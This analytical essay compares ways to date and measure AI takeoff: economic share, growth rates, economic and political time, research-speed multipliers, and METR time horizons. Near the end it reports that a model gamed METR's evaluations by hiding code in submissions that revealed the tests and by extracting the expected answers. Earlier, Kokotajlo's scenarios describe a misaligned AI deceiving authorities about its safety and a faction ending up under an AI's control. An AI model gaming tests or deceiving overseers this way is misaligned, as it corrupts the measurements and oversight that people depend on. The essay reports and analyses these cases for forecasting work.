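In the first row, AI takes over almost the whole economy within a working lifetime and all of Baumann's dates arrive, but the growth that Cotra's definition requires never occurs. In the last row, the world economy starts its first one-year doubling when AI has barely passed Baumann's starting point.

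In Christiano's test, the dividing line between slow and fast takeoff is AI output tripling each year, according to a comment on *A slow takeoff might still look fast* that is apparently by Christiano. At that rate, the economy first doubles in one year when AI goes from 100% to 300% of human output. Over the previous four years, AI goes from almost nothing to 100%, which nearly doubles the economy, and any growth in human output makes up the difference. If AI's output more than triples each year, the takeoff counts as fast, even if the technology itself improves smoothly. A graph in the post similarly shows that AI growing steadily faster than everything else has little effect on GDP until it is close to transforming it.

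The commenter had raised their estimate of the probability of a fast takeoff, as defined by this test, from 30% to 40–50%, but mostly because of scenarios close to the boundary. Complementarity, meaning that people and AI together produce more than the sum of what each would produce alone, makes a fast takeoff less likely. Another commenter thinks complementarity is low enough to ignore.

In a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson measures takeoff by the time AI takes to go from being able to "readily" automate 20% of cognitive tasks to 100%, weighted by the tasks' economic value in 2020. The measure avoids growth rates because bottlenecks might stop AI from raising GDP much even while its abilities grew explosively. "Readily" means that organisations would find it profitable to make the necessary changes and could do so within a year if they made it a priority. There must also be enough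 computing power to run all the copies needed.

Davidson calls the 20% threshold fairly arbitrary. A single success such as self-driving cars might meet a 5% threshold, and by 50% AI might already be transforming the world. The 20% threshold corresponds to about $10 trillion a year, because world GDP was about $100 trillion and roughly half of it went to workers.

The estimate starts from a guess that full automation needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as 20% automation. Effective compute is computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms. If it grows about tenfold every two years in the largest training runs, closing that gap takes eight years. Including AI's help with its own development brought Davidson's best guess down to five years, and letting the uncertain inputs vary brought the median to about three. Davidson's personal estimates, adjusted for things the model left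 out, had the same median, with a 10% chance of less than four months and a 10% chance of more than 20 years. Davidson gave these figures when AI could probably readily automate less than 1% of cognitive tasks, and they are now mainly of historical interest.

### When AI's share falls because AI is cheap

Adding AI's output to people's assumes that either can replace the other, but in most of the economy, tasks depend on each other. If AI provided unlimited diagnosis at almost no cost, a hospital would still need somebody to operate, and most of its spending would go on surgery. Improvements in AI can therefore reduce its share of spending.

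Suppose AI does a fraction b of all tasks and people do the rest, and let A and H be the amounts that AI and people produce at each of their tasks. A standard formula for total output is

output = (bA^r + (1 − b)H^r)^(1/r)

The number r measures how easily tasks substitute for one another. If r is 1, the tasks are perfect substitutes, and if r is below zero, they are complements. The elasticity of substitution, which Demirer and colleagues estimated for software, is 1/(1 − r).

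If each kind of work earns what an extra unit of it adds to output, spending on AI relative to spending on people is

[b/(1 − b)] × (A/H)^r

When r is negative, a rise in A/H makes this ratio smaller. The table gives AI's share of spending when it does 90% of tasks:

| Output per task, AI relative to people (A/H) | Complements (r = −1) | In between (r = 0) | Substitutes (r = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
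| 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 10 | 47% | 90% | 97% |
| 100 | 8% | 90% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 90% | 99.6% |

With r = −1, AI's share falls from 90% to 8% as its output per task rises from the same as people's to 100 times as much. Total output grows about ninefold over the same change, but someone who watched only AI's share would think that AI was disappearing from the economy.

This can make Baumann's reference points come too late. If A/H stays at 100 and r at −1 while AI takes over more tasks, AI's share of spending reaches 10% when it does 92% of tasks, 50% at 99% and 90% at 99.9%. (People who lost their tasks would move into the remaining ones, which would slightly lower the 99% and 99.9% figures.) Almost everything most of us would call the transition happens before Baumann's starting point. Baumann rejected "human-level AI" because AI reaches it only after fixing its worst weaknesses,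 and the economic share has the same defect in this example.

r may not be as low as −1, but that value isn't extreme. It corresponds to an elasticity of 0.5, and *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) cites an estimate of 0.4–0.5 for the elasticity between capital and labour, though this is only a rough guide to the elasticity between tasks. Demirer and colleagues' figure of 0.25 for the stages of software production corresponds to r = −3, which would make AI's share in the example almost zero.

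Farming has already gone through something like this. Agriculture's share of GDP has been falling towards zero because machines succeeded in making food much cheaper. Economists call this pattern Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who observed in 1967 that spending shifts towards the sectors where productivity is hardest to raise.

Aghion and colleagues describe the result as a race between automating more tasks, which raises the automated share of the economy, and the automated tasks getting cheaper, which lowers it. In one of their examples, a constant fraction of the remaining tasks is automated each year, so almost nothing is left for people in the end. The automated share of GDP still levels off at about a third, and workers still earn about two-thirds. If the machines in that economy were all autonomous AI, Baumann's 10% date would arrive but the 50% date never would. Aghion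 and colleagues say that which effect is stronger depends on detailed assumptions about automation that economists don't yet know how to make.

Jones and Tonetti have since tried to learn from history. They find that machines have improved at their tasks at least three percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. They also calculate that, if American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, 87% of the growth in productivity between then and 2023 would not have happened. Better machines for a fixed set of tasks add little, because the other tasks soon hold everything up. These other tasks are the "weak links" in the chain. (Jones and Tonetti identified which tasks had been automated in each year by asking ChatGPT, which they call a "heroic" measurement.)

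They then simulate the future in two ways. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but not until around 2060, after the last weak links are gone. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) objects that this is still too slow. Growth in the fastest scenario is 13% a year by 2040, whereas Bayesian Investor expects at least 30%, with automation happening earlier than Jones considers. This objection is compatible with the weak-links argument, since the formula doesn't determine how soon AI will be able to do the remaining tasks.

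Other work suggests that the fall in AI's share may be temporary. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models an economy in which data improves machines at all tasks, including those on the edge of being automated. Automation then spreads fast enough to outweigh the falling prices, and capital's share rises towards 100% even though the tasks are complements. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) also finds that fully automating production would lower labour's share and raise growth dramatically. But the 10% and 50% dates are still unreliable markers of the transition, because a share that depends on the balance between spreading automation and falling prices can stall or cross the same threshold more than once.

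### Fixed weights

A simple way around the problem is to weight each task by what people spent on it in a base year, as Davidson does with 2020. If AI takes over tasks that accounted for 90% of spending in 2020, its share is 90%, however cheap those tasks later become. In the example above, AI's share would stay at 90% in every row of the table, assuming the tasks had equal value in the base year.

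The weights go out of date, though. Most people in 1700 worked in agriculture, so by that year's weights, machines had taken over most of the economy long before AI. People moved into other work, much of which would have had little or no weight in 1700. Similarly, a measure with 2020 weights could reach 90% while most people did work that hardly existed in 2020. And if AI mainly does new tasks, as in Baumann's footnote, fixed weights don't count that work at all.

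Somebody also has to list the tasks and judge which ones AI can do. Davidson acknowledges that this would be hard to measure and that the economy doesn't have a fixed set of tasks. Statisticians could update the weights every few years, but the cheap tasks would then lose weight at each update, and the original problem would gradually return.

Fixed weights are better for tracking how much of today's work AI can do, which is closest to Baumann's aim, while current spending is better for predicting who will have an income. In the example with r = −1, people do a tenth of the tasks but earn 92% of the money, which matters a great deal for tax and wages.

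### The case against GDP

In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) rejects the economy as a guide for a different reason: by the time AI shows up in the statistics, it may be too late to do anything. He argues that people who forecast AI should care most about the point of no return, after which they can no longer do much to reduce the risk, and that world GDP is "only tenuously and noisily connected" to that point.

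Kokotajlo argues that advances in AI would cause both faster growth and a point of no return, but perhaps through different abilities and after different delays. Anyone who thinks the two will coincide has to show that the abilities are closely related and the delays similar. Kokotajlo thinks the point of no return is reasonably likely to come first, but doesn't claim that it must.

The most convincing of Kokotajlo's scenarios rely on cost and delay:

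- An AI that costs $1 million a day to run is far too expensive to replace office workers, but a political faction might happily pay for one as an adviser and end up under its control.
- A misaligned AI may not need to defeat anyone. If it can persuade the authorities that its safety training worked, time is on its side, and plenty of respected people will already be saying so.
- Rival powers in a cold war might keep their best AI secret and off the market, so that the economy hardly benefits from it.
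- AI might improve so fast that much better systems arrive before businesses have finished installing the earlier ones. World growth could then go from 3% a year to 300% without stopping at 30%.

Jones argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that weak links delay the benefits of AI, because growth takes off only once nearly all of them are gone. But they may bring the risks forward, since breaking one link can break the chain. For example, someone with an AI that is superhuman only at software could do great harm by hacking the financial system or a virology laboratory.

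Kokotajlo also offers a historical precedent. By 1700, Europeans ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the oceans. By then, people elsewhere could do little to change who would be in charge. But world output was still roughly on its ancient trend, and growth didn't really pick up until around 1850.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the essay disputes the figures. Britain's population grew by about 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500, and by 0.39% a year between 1500 and 1700. Even the first rate was very fast by earlier standards. Sustained from 5000 BC to AD 1000, it would have multiplied the population about 4,000 times. So growth in the conquering countries was already unusual, and an observer with good statistics might have noticed. Kokotajlo replied that the point of no return had still passed by the time the change was obvious.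 But he agreed that GDP in the leading countries is a better measure than world GDP, and that the precedent supports the argument less than it had seemed to.

The essay's most general argument is that GDP is a poor guide to the timing of the transition, whether or not the important skills arrive together. If they do, AI goes from being unable to do anything important to being able to do everything within a short time, and GDP accelerates only after the decisive events. If they don't, the skills that speed up the economy could arrive long before or long after the skills that let an AI take control.

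The first half of the fork seems right. The second is weaker, because skills that arrive separately may still arrive in a fairly predictable order. There are many ways to be economically useful and perhaps only a few ways to take over the world, so some of the economically useful skills would probably come first. Kokotajlo considers this objection in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, a version of the essay on the Center on Long-Term Risk's website. He replies that noticeably faster growth might require automating, say, 30% of human tasks, which could easily include enough to cause a point of no return. That is possible, but the reply depends heavily on the 30% figure, which is only an illustration.

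Christiano wasn't persuaded either. According to Kokotajlo, he still expects growth to accelerate first, partly because companies can develop and release AI products much faster than earlier kinds of product. The economy would then have months or years to benefit from each generation before a substantially better one arrived. Matthew Barnett, another commenter, thinks history suggests the opposite. Technologies such as the steam engine and the computer required costly reorganisation, and growth may even have slowed while people paid for it. A reader of the LessWrong copy added that an AI could get people to build things for it without any payment, in which case GDP wouldn't count its activities at all.

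Kokotajlo is mainly thinking of growth, and AI's share of the economy could rise well before growth does. In the second row of the earlier table, AI makes up 10% of the economy when it is adding only five percentage points a year to world growth. But a 10% share requires businesses around the world to install and pay for AI, so Baumann's measure would also miss an AI that was expensive or secret. Davidson's measure doesn't require deployment, but it requires AI to be cheap enough to replace people profitably. Davidson also says the model can't predict when AI will be superhuman at persuasion.

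The argument is therefore a good reason not to wait for economic data before taking precautions. It doesn't count against using AI's share to measure how far the economic transition has gone, which is worth knowing even if it gives no warning. Kokotajlo grants that the value of leading AI companies would be a significantly better guide than GDP, presumably because investors try to anticipate what AI will do.

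### Where AI's share stands in 2026

Nobody seems to have measured the share of the world economy that autonomous AI contributes. The closest figures measure other things. Jones and Tonetti study tasks done by all kinds of capital, from combine harvesters to chatbots. Anthropic's figure for the share of its new code that Claude writes covers one company and doesn't measure the value of the finished products. Forecasts of AI's effect on productivity concern growth rather than shares, and they vary widely. Jones and Tonetti cite two from 2024, one of less than 0.1 percentage points a year over the next decade and one of 0.7.

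AI's share of spending is probably no more than a percent or two, so Baumann's 10% date is still to come. Davidson found estimates of the AI market's size ranging from $10 billion to $100 billion a year, and even the top of that range was only about 0.1% of the world economy. If the market had since grown to ten times the top of the range, it would be about 1%. Software of every kind makes up only about 2% of American GDP.

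Sales are a poor measure of what Baumann meant, however. They include a student's chatbot subscription, which involves little autonomous decision-making, and they leave out any value customers get beyond what they pay, so the lawyer's $2 draft counts as $2 even if it is worth more. If tasks are complements and AI is already very cheap at the ones it does, AI could have a 1% share while doing much more than 1% of the work.

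The version that counts undeployed AI would almost certainly give a higher figure. The best models' recent scores on AutomationBench, the test of simulated office work, make it quite possible that AI has already reached Davidson's 20% starting point, even though its share of spending is still too small to show clearly in the national accounts. The scores don't show, however, that a company could hand over the real work within a year.

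## Physical, economic and political time

Baumann thinks the transition to powerful AI should be measured by how much happens during it, rather than by calendar time. Most people would call it fast if AI went from 10% to 90% of the world economy in five years. But suppose the world already moves about 20 times faster by the time powerful AI arrives, perhaps because of strong biological enhancement or whole brain emulation (running a copy of a person's brain as software). Those five years would then contain as many inventions, bankruptcies and changes of government as a century does now.

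The example is persuasive partly because the people in it have sped up too. An emulated civil servant who thinks 20 times as fast has, in effect, a century to respond. But most people who now expect such an acceleration expect AI to cause it while humans still think at their usual speed, so a human civil servant would have only five years to respond, however much happened in that time.

### Economic time

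Economic time measures a period by how much the economy grows during it. If world output goes from Y₀ to Y₁, and g is today's yearly growth rate, then

economic years = ln(Y₁/Y₀) / ln(1 + g)

Economic time is how long the same growth would take at today's rate. Baumann puts today's growth rate, g, at about 3.5%, which doubles the economy in 20 years, and says that 40 years of economic time would mean a quadrupling. At exactly 3.5%, output would grow by a factor of 3.96 over 40 years.

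If output doubles every year for three years, it grows eightfold. At 3.5% annual growth, that would take about 60 years (ln 8 / ln 1.035), so the three calendar years contain about 60 economic years. If today's economy takes 25 years to double instead of 20, they contain 75. Doubling every year is 20 times today's pace, so Baumann's faster world would look roughly like this in the economic statistics.

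The same takeoff can be fast by one measure and slow by another. In each row of this table, AI goes from 10% to 90% of the economy, but the economy grows at a different rate while it does so:

| Growth of world output | Calendar years | Output multiplied by | Economic years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every year | 3 | 8 | 60 |
| 3.5% a year | 20 | 2 | 20 |
| 1% a year | 30 | 1.35 | 9 |

The takeoff in the top row is the fastest in calendar time and the slowest in economic time, a combination Baumann finds plausible. The bottom row might describe a world in which AI mostly replaces workers, who then find little else to produce.

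Economic time can also hide important differences in speed. In the earlier example where AI's output adds to people's, and people's stays the same, going from 10% to 90% always multiplies total output by nine, which takes 64 economic years. If AI's output grows by 20% a year, the transition takes 24 calendar years. If it grows tenfold a year, the transition takes less than two. Christiano's test for a slow takeoff, a four-year doubling before the first one-year doubling, depends on this difference in speed. Both doublings last 20 years in economic time, so the test has to be stated in calendar time.

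### Political time

Political time is supposed to do the same for social change. Ten political years contain ten times as much change in the relative power of individuals, institutions and values as an average year does now. Baumann isn't sure whether economic growth tracks this closely enough to make a separate measure unnecessary. Politics could lag behind a sudden economic acceleration, and an economic collapse could cause a lot of political change.

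One difficulty, which Baumann mentions in a footnote, is that the total change over a period depends on whether power shifts steadily or drifts at random. If it shifts steadily in one direction, ten ordinary years bring ten times as much change as one. If it drifts at random, later years often undo earlier changes, and the typical distance from the starting point grows only with the square root of time, so ten ordinary years bring about 3.2 times as much change as one.

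Under random drift, political years don't add up. One ordinary decade lasts 3.2 political years, but two decades in a row last 4.5 instead of 6.4. Political time could instead be defined as the number of ordinary years needed to produce a given amount of change, but the answer would then depend heavily on how power changes. If the AI transition shifts power by 20 times as much as an average year does, it is equivalent to 20 years of normal politics under steady trends and 400 years under random drift.

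Real politics is presumably a mixture of trend and random drift. Suppose a country's power rises by one unit a year on trend and also moves up or down by about three units a year at random. The net effect of the random moves is typically larger than the trend for the first nine years. Over a century, the trend adds 100 units, while the random moves typically add or subtract about 30. So random drift may be the better model for an election or two, and a trend may be the better model for the rise of a great power.

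It isn't clear how to measure any of this. A crude index might take each country's share of world output or military spending and add up how much shifts between countries in a year. If three blocs' shares go from 40%, 35% and 25% to 38%, 36% and 26%, two percentage points have moved. But it would miss power that moves within a country, say from a legislature to a president or a company. Including values would be harder, since somebody would have to decide how much military spending equals a given change in support for democracy.

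METR faced a similar problem in its pilot study *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) and settled for proxies. It wanted forecasts of how society would change if AI progress became three times as fast. It used an unprecedented rise in world energy consumption as a sign of extremely rapid growth, and an unprecedented fall in consumption and a higher risk of disasters on the scale of COVID-19 as signs of instability. Energy statistics are fairly easy to check, but the proxies measure upheaval without showing who gained from it. If a small group used AI to take over a government quietly, the proxies might not change at all.

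Political time is therefore a reasonable thing to ask about, but for now no one can put a defensible number on it.

### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) later used a similar measure in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, counting in years of technological progress at the pace of the past century. They think it more likely than not that AI would drive a century's worth of progress in less than a decade, starting around when AI contributes as much to research as people do.

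They compare the growth of human and AI research effort. Human effort grows by less than 5% a year, while AI's would grow about 25-fold a year if recent trends continue. Progress wouldn't speed up in proportion, because ideas get harder to find and researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's work. In their model, progress at ten times the usual pace for a decade requires research effort to grow at least 600-fold over that decade. They raise this to 10,000-fold to allow for laboratory equipment and for experiments that can't be sped up. Even in their conservative scenario, AI's research effort grows ten-million-fold.

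That is a very large margin, but the allowance for physical constraints is a guess. It may also be the wrong kind of allowance, because by Amdahl's law, waiting for experiments could cap a field's speed however much thinking AI adds. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that drug development and high-energy physics would speed up less than mathematics or computer science, but reply that the average could still reach a century's progress in a decade if enough other fields advanced quickly.

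A century of technological progress is also much less than a century of economic time. In their model, technology raises productivity by about 1.25% a year, so productivity is 3.5 times as high after 100 years. By Baumann's formula, that gain alone amounts to 36 economic years. Ordinary economic growth is faster because it also comes from adding workers and machines.

To show what such a decade would be like, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast. The Second World War lasts about seven months. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. If everything sped up equally, they say, history would take the same course, only sooner. In that case, Baumann is clearly right to ignore physical time.

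But technology can speed up without people speeding up. In a second version of the thought experiment, technology changes as much as it really did between 1925 and 2025, but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day, so people have a tenth as much time to think about each new development. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations over Cuba, wrote that if they had had to decide within 24 hours, they would have taken a different course, "filled with far more risks".

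### Years of research at human pace

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo, uses a narrower measure. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) define a multiplier for the speed of AI research as the number of weeks researchers would need without AI to match one week of progress with it. The multiplier counts progress from better algorithms but not from extra computing power. With a multiplier of 5, research that would take people five years without AI takes one year.

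The multiplier is usually much smaller than the speed-up in any single task. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that if AI made coding about 100 times as fast, research as a whole would go only five times as fast, because researchers would still have to wait for experiments and interpret the results. But they think Amdahl's law limits the multiplier less strictly than it seems to. Even if half of researchers' time went on running experiments and that part never got faster, an AI that was much better at choosing experiments could more than double the pace of research, because researchers would learn more from each one.

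One step in their forecast shows how the conversion works. It goes from AI that can do the job of the best human AI researcher to AI that is vastly better than any of them. They estimate that people working alone would need 19 years for this. The multiplier is 25 at the start of the step and 250 at the end. If it stayed at 25, the step would take 19/25 of a year, or about nine months. If it instead rises exponentially as the work proceeds, we have to divide each small piece of work by the multiplier at that point and add up the results, which gives

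19 × (1 − 1/10) / (25 × ln 10) ≈ 0.3 years

or a little under four months. This matches the median from their simulation.

The 19-year estimate affects this result more than the multiplier does. Kokotajlo and Lifland give the 19-year estimate an 80% range of 2.3 to 380 years, which the same formula turns into anything from two weeks to six years. One of their survey-based estimates gives the starting multiplier a 90% range of 5 to 112. If the multiplier still rose tenfold during the step, the calendar time would run from about 18 months down to three and a half weeks, which is a much narrower range.

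The 19-year figure depends heavily on one earlier guess. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that the field will have put in the equivalent of 10 years of research when AI matches a typical researcher at a leading company, and that people would need another 5 years to get from there to AI that matches the best researcher. That step multiplies the total by 1.5. Kokotajlo and Lifland define the next step as twice as large, so the total has to grow by a factor of 1.5 twice, from 15 years to about 34, which takes 19 more years. If the guess is 10 years instead of 5, the total has to double twice, from 20 to 80, which takes 60 more years, and the calendar time rises from under four months to about eleven. They say the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement.

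People have since tried to measure the multiplier, and their results depend on what they think AI is multiplying. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) explains that the doubled pace METR estimated at Anthropic implies that the past year brought roughly as much progress as two years at the earlier pace. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI itself accounts for a 1.7-fold speed-up.

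Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starts from the same doubling and derives two larger multipliers:

- Progress comes from better algorithms and from more computing power. If the whole doubles in speed because of the algorithms, they must be improving about two to three times as fast.
- Better algorithms come from researchers' labour and from computing power for experiments. If these matter about equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Ideas have also been getting harder to find more quickly, so Cotra's rough estimate for labour today is 10 times.

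So the past year at Anthropic may have contained two years of progress, and its researchers now work at a rate of ten years' labour per year. Cotra compares them to people in a bubble who experience ten days for every day that passes outside. The calculation depends on an assumption about how labour and computing power combine, but its result is roughly in line with the 12-fold gain that Anthropic's staff informally report.

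Estimates of how much AI helps researchers already differed widely in August. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) lists a METR study that found a gain of 1.04 to 1.2 times, a private estimate of 1.7, Kokotajlo's own median of 2 and a survey of Anthropic's staff that averaged 4. Disagreements of this size can move a forecast by years. When the AI Futures Project rebuilt its model, the forecast date for full automation of coding moved about three to five years later, and *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model Dec 2025 Update* (2025) attributes much of the change to smaller assumed speed-ups before full automation.

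The conversion eventually stops making sense, because AI might make discoveries that people alone never would, just as people have made discoveries that chimpanzees never would. Those discoveries would take an infinite number of human-only years, so the multiplier would be infinite too. Kokotajlo and Lifland raise this problem and say they aren't sure how to handle it.

### When growth stops or prices change

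Economic time has a similar problem when growth is zero or negative. Baumann accepts that the measure breaks down in that case, and assumes that growth will be positive apart from temporary dips. If output is flat for ten years, no economic time passes. If a war halves output, the formula gives minus 20 years, even though a great deal of power may have changed hands.

A less obvious problem is that growth depends on which year's prices statisticians use. Suppose people spend half their money on computing and half on nursing. Computing output then rises 100-fold while its price falls by 99%, and nothing about nursing changes. People still spend half their money on each. The growth in total output is:

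| Prices used | Output multiplied by | Economic years |
|---|---|---|
| From before the change | 50.5 | 114 |
| Updated continuously | 10 | 67 |
| From after the change | 2 | 20 |

At the old prices, each new unit of computing counts for as much as it did when computing was expensive. At the new prices, the new units count for very little, and nursing, which hasn't changed, makes up most of the economy even at the start. Updating the prices as they change is a sensible compromise, and official statistics often do something like it, but it doesn't show how much "really" happened. The three methods give similar answers when relative prices change little. They would give very different answers in an AI transition that made some things almost free and left others as expensive as before, which is the kind many economists expect.

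### What stays on the calendar

The more serious objection is that many of the ways people respond to change are tied to calendar time. If output doubles every year for three years, the takeoff lasts 60 economic years. Sixty ordinary years would give two generations of politicians time to learn from their mistakes, but this takeoff would be over before an American president elected at the start had finished one term, and before most drugs then entering clinical trials had reached patients. If governments face one serious new decision per economic year, they now have a year for each, but would have only 18 days during this takeoff.

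MacAskill and Moorhouse note that political terms and chief executives' tenures usually last years, and that replacing someone can take months or longer. So the people in charge when a fast takeoff begins will probably be in charge for most of it. Courts also need time to hear evidence, as do voters to notice that a policy has failed.

Some of these delays can be shortened. Parliaments can call early elections, regulators can approve some drugs faster, and AI advisers might help officials understand a problem in an afternoon instead of a month. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect such advice to help significantly, but still expect human brains and institutional schedules to limit good decisions. Officials would also have to be willing and legally able to use the advice, and civil servants who work on sensitive matters often can't easily use the best models.

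Baumann keeps physical time as one of the three measures, so none of this contradicts the essay. A takeoff that is slow in economic time leaves plenty of time to react only if the people and institutions that have to react speed up along with the economy, as they do in Baumann's example of brain emulation. Someone who hears that takeoff will be slow in economic time may overlook this condition.

### Choosing a measure

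Physical time is the right measure for anything people have to finish by a deadline, such as passing a law, negotiating a treaty or training safety inspectors, and unlike economic and political time, nobody has to estimate it.

Economic time is better for comparing transitions in worlds that grow at different rates, or for estimating how much production will have changed by the end. For example, a century of growth at 1% a year, the rate that world growth reached with the Industrial Revolution, is only 29 economic years. The three-year takeoff contains twice as much growth, and knowing this is useful for planning power stations or a tax system.

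Political time suits questions about whether influence will last. A charity that spends ten years building support within a political party wants to know whether that party will still have power when AI matters most, and it can't infer that from the date or the size of the economy. In practice, the charity would do better to ask about the institutions it depends on than to wait for a general index.

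In a race between developers, the importance of a lead depends on how much research it represents. If a company is six calendar months ahead and its research goes ten times as fast as it used to, its lead equals five years of research at the old pace. Rivals might once have closed a six-month gap by hiring away its staff or stealing its methods, but hiring and spying may not have sped up as much.

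## Narrower thresholds that can be dated

Several researchers have replaced the single AGI date with a scale or a series of narrower thresholds, hoping that two people with the same evidence would then name the same date. Some of these thresholds come much closer to that goal than "AGI" does, but each still depends on people's choices.

### Giving people a time limit

In 2023 the AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed calling a system a *t-AGI* if it beats most human experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t for each task. A 1-second AGI has to recognise objects in pictures and tell whether a sentence is grammatical. A 1-hour AGI has to sit exams and do most of the tasks in office jobs, and a 1-month AGI has to supervise large projects and make scientific discoveries. Ngo thought a 1-year AGI would beat people at basically everything, because people can almost always split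 longer projects into shorter ones.

Ngo extended the idea to groups to describe AI that surpasses any individual. A (t, n)-AGI beats any n people working together for time t, and Ngo usually uses "superintelligence" to mean a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI. Time and group size aren't interchangeable. In an hour, a thousand people can count a city's ballots but can't write a good novel, though one person might write one in a thousand hours. So an AI could outdo a thousand people working for an hour long before it outdid one person working for a thousand hours, or the reverse.

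A series of dates is more informative than one. In 2023 Ngo thought AI had reached the one-second threshold, was close to the one-minute threshold, and was a couple of years short of the one-hour threshold. We learn much more from this than from "not AGI yet". But the definition uses "most" twice, and someone still has to list the tasks.

The scale also works best if a task's length determines how hard it is for AI. GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all the FrontierMath problems, some of which take specialists days, but failed most of AutomationBench, whose tasks would probably take a clerk less than an hour. It might be a 1-day AGI at mathematics but not yet a 1-hour AGI at administration. Its overall rating would then depend on how many tasks of each kind are on the list.

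### METR's time horizon

METR, the organisation that assessed the pace of research at Anthropic, measures something similar on a fixed set of tasks. It introduced the 50% time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). This is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that an AI completes half the time. It describes how hard the task is, and an AI that succeeds is typically several times faster than a person. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the estimate takes four steps:

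1. METR pays professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt each task, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times.
2. It runs the AI on each task six times, and a program scores the results.
3. It fits a curve that predicts the AI's chance of success from the human time.
4. It finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve has the form

ln(p/(1 − p)) = β(log₂h − log₂t)

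where p is the chance of success, t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the right-hand side is zero and p is 50%. The same curve gives a horizon for any other success rate, and Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, define it in that general way.

METR estimates that GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes and that GPT-5, released in August 2025, had one of 2 hours 17 minutes. Horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, and have grown faster since. METR released new results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks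 that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling every 3.6 months.

"AI reaches a 40-hour time horizon" seems to be a threshold that can be dated, because it doesn't mention human-level ability and METR has a written procedure for checking it.

### How the success rate moves the date

METR also reports horizons for an 80% success rate, and they are much shorter. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, gives METR's two figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. The first is about 5.5 times the second, a gap of 2.5 doublings. If horizons double every four months, AI will reach any given task length at 80% about ten months after it reaches it at 50%. The last two rows of this table extend GPT-5's curve to higher success rates:

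| Success rate | GPT-5's horizon | Doublings behind the 50% horizon | Delay, doubling every 4 months | Delay, doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 h 17 min | 0 | None | None |
| 80% | 25 min | 2.5 | 10 months | 17 months |
| 90% | 9 min | 3.9 | 16 months | 27 months |
| 99% | 30 seconds | 8.1 | 33 months | 57 months |

AI reached "two-hour software tasks" at a 50% success rate in August 2025. Assuming a four-month doubling time, it reached them at 80% in about June 2026 and will reach them at 99% in spring 2028. A 50% success rate might be enough for a hobbyist but probably not for a bank. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could spoil the result.

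A model that succeeds half the time on tasks of a given length can still get consistent results on many of them. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### How well anyone can measure it

Even with an agreed success rate, the measurement is rough. METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95% confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours, which is 3.6 doublings wide, or about 15 months of progress at one doubling every four months. There were few long tasks to test the model on, and METR (2026) said in January that it had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. By May it was warning that measurements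 above 16 hours were unreliable. The November results use longer tasks, which should help.

The growth rate of AI time horizons seems more certain than their absolute length. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But if the people METR timed were unusually fast or slow, by as much as one person typically differs from another, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3. That is 1.2 doublings, so the date when horizons passed eight hours, or any other threshold, would move about five months earlier or later.

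Some doublings are harder than others. Nguyen and Fithian found that between about 2 and 30 minutes, tasks that take people longer are hardly any harder for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This also makes the 90% row of the table doubtful, because if success barely changes over that range, GPT-5's true 90% horizon could be much shorter than nine minutes.

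The uncertainty from other choices is harder to quantify. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the result depended heavily on how METR scored cheating. On one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions that revealed the tests METR would use. On another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. Counting these as successes because the model got the right result gives an earlier date for the threshold than counting them as failures.

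The measured horizon also depends on the test set-up. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra's 50% horizon at probably 15–40 minutes when the model must answer without writing out its reasoning. That estimate uses a different set of tasks, so it isn't strictly comparable with the figure of a working week, but the gap between them is very large.

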